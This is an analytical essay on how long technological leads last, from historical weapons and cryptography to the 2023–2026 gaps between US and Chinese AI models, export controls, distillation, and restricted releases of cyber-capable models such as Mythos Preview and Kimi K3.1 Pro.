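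The reverse happened with radar. Christian Hülsmeyer, a German, demonstrated the first practical device in 1904, but Britain had the advantage in 1940 because it had built radar into a system for directing its air defences. In both cases, the first developer lacked the idea that made the invention decisive.

Horowitz expects technologies driven by private companies to reach many armed forces quickly, which would narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe (2023) disagree in *Engines of power*, which is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and need many other changes before they bring much benefit. To electrify, an army that buys a dynamo also needs trained electricians, suppliers and spare parts, and it has to draw most of these from the civilian economy.

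Their main comparison is between Russia and Britain before the First World War. Russian forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia's weak electrical industry kept it from electrifying its armed forces as thoroughly as Britain did. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, so a general lack of money or competence in its armed forces can't fully explain the gap in electrification. The comparison is careful, but it covers only two countries and two technologies, so it doesn't prove a rule.

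Ding argues more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from the industrial revolutions did so by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, more than by dominating the newest industries. Japan's electronics companies frightened American politicians in the 1980s, but between 2000 and 2005 Americans still used computers at nearly twice the Japanese rate.

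Horowitz and Ding mostly disagree about what counts as having a technology. Many countries can obtain a technology quickly, as Horowitz expects, but far fewer can use it throughout an army or an economy, and doing so takes decades.

### Why some weapons take so long to copy

Even if rivals copy most products within a few years, China has taken much longer to develop fighter engines, despite having plenty of money and many spies. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea and Mauro Gilli, 2019) examines why by comparing China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. The Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, still without the engines its designers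 wanted.

The Gillis argue that weapons have become much more complex. A modern fighter has far more parts that affect one another than earlier weapons did, so a small error in one can ruin the whole aircraft. Designers often discover such errors only by building and testing, and a stolen drawing doesn't contain what they learned. In 1906 a country with good shipyards, steelworks and gun makers already had most of the skills to build a battleship, but a country that makes excellent cars and phones today has few of the skills to build a stealth fighter.

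On this account, whether the follower's existing industry can do the work matters more than whether the goods are military or commercial. The cases fit this account better than a simple division between the two.

| | Ordinary industrial skill is nearly enough | The follower needs years of specialised experience |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Most of the products in the 1981 survey, usually within a few years | Engines for large airliners, which China has pursued for decades |
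| Military | Dreadnought battleships, about 3 years; the first Soviet jet engines, about 3 years | Stealth fighters, 12 years or more |

One product in seven was as expensive to copy as to invent. These products belong on the right-hand side of the table, although they were ordinary commercial goods. Mansfield's averages and the Gillis' cases are therefore compatible and describe different parts of the same range.

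The findings also conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Economists usually record the date when any competing product appears, whereas military analysts ask when a rival has something as good. China followed the F-22 in 2017 by the economists' standard, but may not have done so yet by the analysts' standard.

Military leads can also last for reasons other than complexity. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a US Air Force thesis, compares early radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. Brow estimates that the American advantage in stealth lasted nearly twenty years, from the mid-1980s to 2002. Strict secrecy helped it last, as did the collapse of the Soviet Union, the only rival able to pay for a response. Russia and China ended the advantage by building better air defences, long before either had a stealth fighter in service. A follower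 may therefore be able to counter a weapon it cannot copy. But Brow's three cases are all famous successes, so they can't show how long a military lead usually lasts.

### Public-key cryptography, found twice

Sometimes a first developer hides its technology so well that somebody else gets to shape it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, and governments spent a great deal on delivering keys. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in a classified paper that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle. He got the idea from a wartime Bell telephone company report. It described a listener who adds noise to the phone line while the other person speaks and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper hears only the mixture.

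In 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found the workable mathematical method that Ellis lacked. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can easily decrypt it. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ saw little immediate use for these methods on the slow computers of the time and kept them secret.

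| Discovery | GCHQ | Open research | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared key, in principle | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The American researchers invented the methods without knowing of the British work. They published them, their universities patented them, and companies and academics turned them into the standards that came to protect internet traffic. GCHQ revealed its part only in December 1997. By then the methods were named after other people, and GCHQ had had no public say in how anyone used them.

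The American government also lost control of strong encryption. For years it used export rules to limit the technology abroad, but it relaxed most of them in 2000 after pressure from companies that wanted to sell secure software.

GCHQ might still have been right to keep quiet. Its job was to read other people's messages, and publishing in 1973 would have given the rest of the world good encryption sooner. But secrecy could only delay that, because the problem was interesting and a few good academics could do the mathematics. Publishing would at least have given GCHQ a voice in the standards. Selection bias affects this example too, since people know about the British discovery because outsiders made it again. If an agency has made a discovery that nobody has since repeated, it may still be secret and so missing from historians' counts.

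### How often the US government controlled an invention

Unlike GCHQ, most first developers do not belong to a government. One exploratory count, made to help forecast who will control the first highly capable AI, covers 27.5 important technologies invented since the 1880s, from the car to a synthetic bacterial genome. It defines control as the power to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology at the time of its invention. It gives partial credit for technologies that several developers shared, so the electronic computer counts as one-third under American government control.

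| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| Invented during the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Invented in peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cost less | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The US government has controlled important inventions more often in wartime and when they were expensive. The link with expense is plausible, since few others could pay for a Manhattan Project, but the numbers are very small. If a company had controlled one of the government's three expensive technologies, the government's share of expensive technologies would have been 25 per cent, almost the same as its share of cheaper ones. The list also leaves out CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, and it does not date every invention from the same stage of development.

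The most useful result is probably that the American government controlled roughly 28 per cent of important technologies when they were invented, while companies, universities and other governments controlled the rest. This share does not measure how long control lasted. The atomic bomb counts as a technology under American control, even though the Soviet Union had one four years later.

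## How long leads in AI have lasted, 2023 to 2026

Private companies built the leading AI models of the 2020s. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Since 2023, the most capable models at any given date, called the frontier, have usually come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies mostly sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep secret. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), more often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

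Researchers measure lags in AI with test scores, because models improve gradually and no single event marks when a follower has caught up. By contrast, historians can measure the Soviet lag in atomic weapons to the day, using the dates of the first bomb tests.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers usually measure a lead by taking a follower's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and counting the days since a frontier model first scored that high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026.

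| Counting from 1 September to | Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag |
|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot first released the model | 52 days |
| 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights | 64 days |
| 3 December, when Raschka made the comparison | 93 days |

The 52-day figure is the most comparable to the lags between atomic tests, because it runs from one developer's public demonstration to another's. The 64-day figure matters more to someone who wants to run the model without depending on Moonshot. The 93-day figure measures how far the best open-weight model trailed in December, and it grows each day until someone publishes a better one.

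All three look backward, so they don't show how long Moonshot will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with a score of 368. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and tried in July to forecast it for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced on 7 April but released only to selected users. By extending the trend in scores, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, or around the end of 2026 if the fastest Chinese laboratories kept up their pace.

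Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. Six and a half months after the April announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, which was almost as capable as Mythos Preview, on Artificial Analysis's scale. But scaling01 had made the forecast on a different scale, where Chinese models do worse.

### Why the estimates disagree

Moonshot released its previous flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and how far it trailed the frontier depended on the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's main index, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from the strong results that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*. More than half the weight in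 Artificial Analysis's index goes to fairly short programming tasks and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 was good at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

Epoch's index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. In its simplest version, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

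1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit a large table of results, which lets them compare models that took different tests.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, it appeared about two months behind. Both organisations had an interest in the answer, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's model solved 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can train on tasks like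 the public ones, so the private scores are probably the better guide.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American score was at or below that day's best Chinese score. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

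Epoch found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from the three months it reported in October 2025 for the period since 2023. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was clearly better after allowing for error. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months, so this choice matters more than the rise from three months to four. Six months is probably nearer the truth than four, because the average gap in points was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It also falls within the four to seven months that a British government institute had estimated for hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

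Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena's scores work like the chess ratings they are modelled on, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

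This result is consistent with Epoch's, because voters may see little difference between two models' answers to everyday questions even when one model is months behind in difficult mathematics or programming. The percentage gaps reported in the news also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on each test have been rising. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October.

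Public scores also leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only on 9 June. Counting from the public release could make a lag about three and a half months too short. The error would be smaller if the follower also held its model back. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, thinks that American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and that the gap "may in fact be widening" as a result, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

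### What shortens the lag

AI companies that were behind have caught up partly by using published research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and the companies that followed OpenAI used it for their own models.

Competitors have also hired people from the leaders, as Moses Brown hired Samuel Slater. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by the end of 2023, several to found companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and brought tacit knowledge of how to run a very large training project.

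Distillation is a newer way to catch up, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It resembles copying a machine from a specimen, except that the follower needs only paid access to the original and never sees its weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

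A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The timing loosely fits Washington's view, since scaling01 found that Chinese scores began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. But scaling01 lists other possible explanations, such as training aimed at popular benchmarks and followers being able to see which directions have worked. The projects in the documents are also much smaller than the copying that American officials allege. Distillation has probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show that it mattered most.

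Followers also need less computing power than the first developer did. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, less than a sixth as many. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese efficiency partly to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. A follower can use such methods from the beginning, and can often rent better chips for the same money.

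### What lengthens it

Matching an old model cheaply is easier than matching the newest one, because American companies spend their own savings on larger models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that these companies have bet on having more and better hardware. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but Chinese laboratories have partly avoided the controls by renting computers abroad. Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

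An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to provide American chips to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That is a small amount for training a leading model. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 somewhat weaker chips to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and the largest models have grown a great deal since.

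OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, one insider told Reuters. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses its foreign computers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). As with the export bans on cotton machinery, followers blocked from one route have turned to others.

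Several news outlets predicted from these delays that the gap would widen. According to one headline, Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind (Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). These are forecasts, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders. On Raschka's measure, however, the lag when the weights were published had fallen from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot trained both before the new chip rule, so the rule's effect can appear only in models released later. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from the rule and how much from the crackdown on distillation, because both tightened at about the same time.

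### Changes of leader

The American laboratories have also overtaken one another. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 on Arena and Google's scored 1,117, a gap at which OpenAI's model would win about three votes in four. By March 2026 Anthropic led, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, all within 25 points of one another. Epoch's scores for publicly available models rank the companies differently that month, but the lead changes just as quickly.

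| Developer with the top public score on Epoch's index | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 August to 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| Google | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 to 19 February 2026 | 70 days |
| Google | 19 February to 5 March 2026 | 14 days |
| OpenAI | 5 March 2026 to at least 28 May, when the analysis ended | 84 days or more |

Some of these changes may not be real. The best models were often less than a point apart, while the margin of error on each score was several points. An earlier edition of the index still ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that December. Including Mythos Preview would probably have put Anthropic on top from April, and by scaling01's figures, Mythos Preview's successor, Fable 5, took the public lead in June. The table does show that every lead was small enough for measurement errors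 to matter.

Some leads come from doing something new rather than scoring a little higher. OpenAI was not the first company with a capable chatbot when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but both held back from releasing them. OpenAI then extended its lead with GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival overtook GPT-4 on Arena until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did a year later.

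OpenAI kept its lead in users longer than its lead in model quality. In October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. By then, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released models of similar quality. People were used to ChatGPT, and a few months' difference in test scores gave them little reason to switch.

The lead in reasoning models was much shorter. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding steps that lead to correct results. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the full chain of steps from users, partly to stop competitors from training on them. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and published both the weights and the method. In February 2025, R1 came within five points of OpenAI's o1 on Arena.

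DeepSeek did not stay level with OpenAI for long. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, came out in April 2025, and according to Epoch no Chinese model had passed it by the end of the year. Google and Anthropic, which could afford more computing, kept up with OpenAI more easily. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score on Epoch's index in March 2025, so OpenAI lost its lead in reasoning models about six months after introducing them.

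## Whether the leading AI developers shaped what others did

A lead of a few months is too short for one company to decide who has a technology, but it may be long enough to set an example. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have tried to set norms and safety practices for the industry, at first by publishing policies. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and refused to sell its best model to the public.

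### Promises on paper

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of danger that a model might reach, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promised particular safeguards for each. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, was among the sixteen, but Moonshot and DeepSeek were not.

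The later frameworks resemble Anthropic's closely enough that some of the resemblance must come from imitation. But there were other influences too. A non-profit group now called METR had helped to work out the idea, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

The safety frameworks bind the companies only loosely, because each company can change its own. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its protections fell behind, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. The Seoul commitments have no means of enforcement. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of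 up to $1 million per violation, but the companies still set most of the requirements in their frameworks.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the preceding weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in widely used video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, mostly without human help.

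Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who got the model instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's rival Google, were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

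Anthropic did not expect to keep exclusive control for long. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, estimated that another developer would release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months. Anthropic intended the head start to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model. It also gave the company time to build safeguards that could detect and block dangerous answers. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model.

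The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called it a departure from how companies had released frontier models. That is mostly right, but OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months in 2019, fearing people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. The danger from GPT-2 proved modest. There was better evidence of danger from Mythos Preview from the beginning, because the makers of OpenBSD and the video software had already repaired the flaws Anthropic described.

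### How long the head start lasted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability partly with a simulated attack on a small corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three runs out of ten. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two.

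The comparison soon changed, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May it published results for a newer one.

| Model | When AISI published the result | Complete runs out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 (3 in AISI's May figures) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

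The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten runs is a small sample, and two equally good models would show a gap as wide as three successes against six by chance more than a third of the time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses broader evidence, an index of about fifteen hacking tests. Epoch estimated that the version Anthropic's partners used was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The gap between them was therefore four or five months of ordinary progress. People had underestimated it because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. The estimates are very uncertain,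 with Epoch's range for Mythos Preview running from three to 13 months. Even so, a lead of four or five months is shorter than the minimum of six months that Anthropic had given.

Open-weight models were further behind. In July AISI compared them with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its longer simulations. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months earlier, and got about as far in the 32-step simulation as a model nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

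Such a lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the July figures could not show how soon an open-weight model would match those two models.

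Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic's announcement and completed the 32-step simulation once in ten runs. That ended the closed models' lead only by the loosest standard, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap is larger than the step counts suggest because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

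Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of that gap in October. On three new simulations with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected users on 9 June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Kimi K3.1 Pro was released four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published almost five months after. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had reached roughly Mythos Preview's level within seven months of Anthropic's announcement, near the short end of the company's forecast.

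OpenAI caught up much sooner than Anthropic had predicted, but GPT-5.5 did less to end the defenders' head start than you would expect from the scores. OpenAI also limited who could use its model's hacking skills, so attackers did not gain them in April. Anthropic lost exclusive control within weeks, and the head start then depended on both companies' restraint. It ended at the latest when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

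### What defenders got out of it

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in their software. The total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

Better AI may explain less of this than it seems to. Anthropic was giving its partners free use of Mythos Preview, and some older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model was clearly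 ahead at turning flaws into attacks, but perhaps not at finding them.

The defenders' head start is much the same whether the flaws were found because of the model's ability or the money spent searching. Anthropic's warning led dozens of large organisations to search their code at the same time, and later open-weight models cannot be used to exploit the repaired flaws on updated machines. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

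### Restricted access among American companies

OpenAI gives vetted defenders less restricted versions of its models through a programme called Trusted Access, and puts strict limits on the versions it sells to the public. It launched the programme in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was not copying Glasswing. Both companies had the same reasons to limit access. They run their models on their own computers, so they can check who is asking and cut off a customer, and they would face much of the blame if a customer used their product to attack a hospital.

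Anthropic's arrangements later came to resemble OpenAI's more closely. If someone asks Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, to find flaws in a piece of software, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to an Anthropic manager in South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). When Fable 5 came out in June, about 200 organisations, including the US government, had the unrestricted model. In August the company put Mythos 5 into a security product and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who could show that they qualified, so any security team could now apply to a programme that had begun by inviting a few dozen organisations.

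White House officials also urged Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, on grounds of national security, the Wall Street Journal reported in late April. Anthropic nonetheless expanded access from a little over 50 organisations to about 200 by June. At the same time the administration was considering safety reviews for new models, which gave every American developer a reason to show that it could police itself.

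In the summer of 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, overseen by the US government, to test frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the law could make this compulsory once the tests were shown to work. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark takes the proposal as a sign that the industry now agrees that outsiders with some link to government should test powerful models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has made similar proposals, so he has an interest in finding a consensus. But he also traces the American norm to testing methods that government and industry developed together, which is evidence against crediting any single company.

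### Open weights without effective safeguards

A developer can restrict access only while it keeps the model's weights private. Once it publishes them, it can no longer see who is using the model, ban a customer or withdraw the product, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Clark points out that most AI safety policy ideas assume a few companies run models they control.

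UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models in the summer of 2026. One of those models was GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai may still have complied with them, because they let each company decide which risks were too great. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive work either, but Moonshot still released the weights.

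Anthropic may have limited Kimi K3's hacking skills by accident. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, Fable's refusal to help with hacking would have kept those skills out of the copied material, which might help to explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at attacks than at ordinary programming. According to The Decoder, the test results support the accusation. But this evidence is circumstantial, because training a model mainly for office work and programming would produce a similar pattern. The weakness lasted only until the next model, three months later.

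### Moonshot trims its own model

Moonshot's engineers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at hacking as they trained it, though they had not set out to teach it this. Some of the skill came from security material in the general training data, and some from security exercises among the tasks used in its reward-based training. Before releasing the weights, they removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything (Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

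| Model | Score on Moonshot's own hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but left it far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The cut did little visible harm to its other skills. On a test of programming agents, it scored 65.7 per cent, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But the cut achieved only so much, because anyone who wanted an open-weight model for hacking could choose one that did better on the hacking test, according to the DeepSeek figure in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

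The cut may not last either. In October AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose makers had used a similar method, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but users might be able to undo it with further training. This method may be harder to use against hacking, which overlaps so much with the programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot's choice has several plausible explanations, but it is still the clearest sign that restraint had spread to open-weight developers, whose safeguards AISI had found very weak in the summer.

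One is government pressure. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that about a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have begun training the two versions before that proposal appeared, though it may well have known what was coming. The White House had also accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot depended on foreign data centres and sold to foreign customers, so it had good reason to look responsible.

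Moonshot's own interests gave it the same incentive. If criminals had used Kimi K3.1 Pro in a serious attack, Moonshot could not have switched the model off, and governments might have stopped companies from using it. The risk was much smaller in July, when the model solved a third of the tasks, than in October, when the unfiltered version solved nine in ten. Because the pressure and the danger grew over the same three months, it is hard to judge how much the pressure mattered.

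Imitation of Anthropic is the weakest explanation for the timing, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 without effective safeguards three months after Anthropic set its example. The methods also differed. Anthropic kept the skill in its model and chose who could use it, whereas Moonshot had to weaken its model because it could not choose its users.

The closed developers did, however, influence how far Moonshot went. The company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that standard, the limit on what Moonshot will release rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases something stronger. But the comparison is not quite fair, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the makers of the strongest closed models blocked their full hacking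 capabilities or reserved them for vetted defenders. A three-month wait gives defenders with early access some time to repair their software, but it does not reproduce the leaders' restrictions on their own models.

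## Whether a lead in highly capable AI would last longer

Leads in AI have so far lasted months, but many people expect later ones to last longer because AI models can help build their successors. Unlike a spinning frame, an AI model can write code, propose experiments and analyse the results, which is much of what AI researchers do. If that help became large enough, the first developer to get it might pull away from rivals who were only a few months behind. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which each model speeds up work on the next until AI progresses far faster than people alone could manage.

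### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

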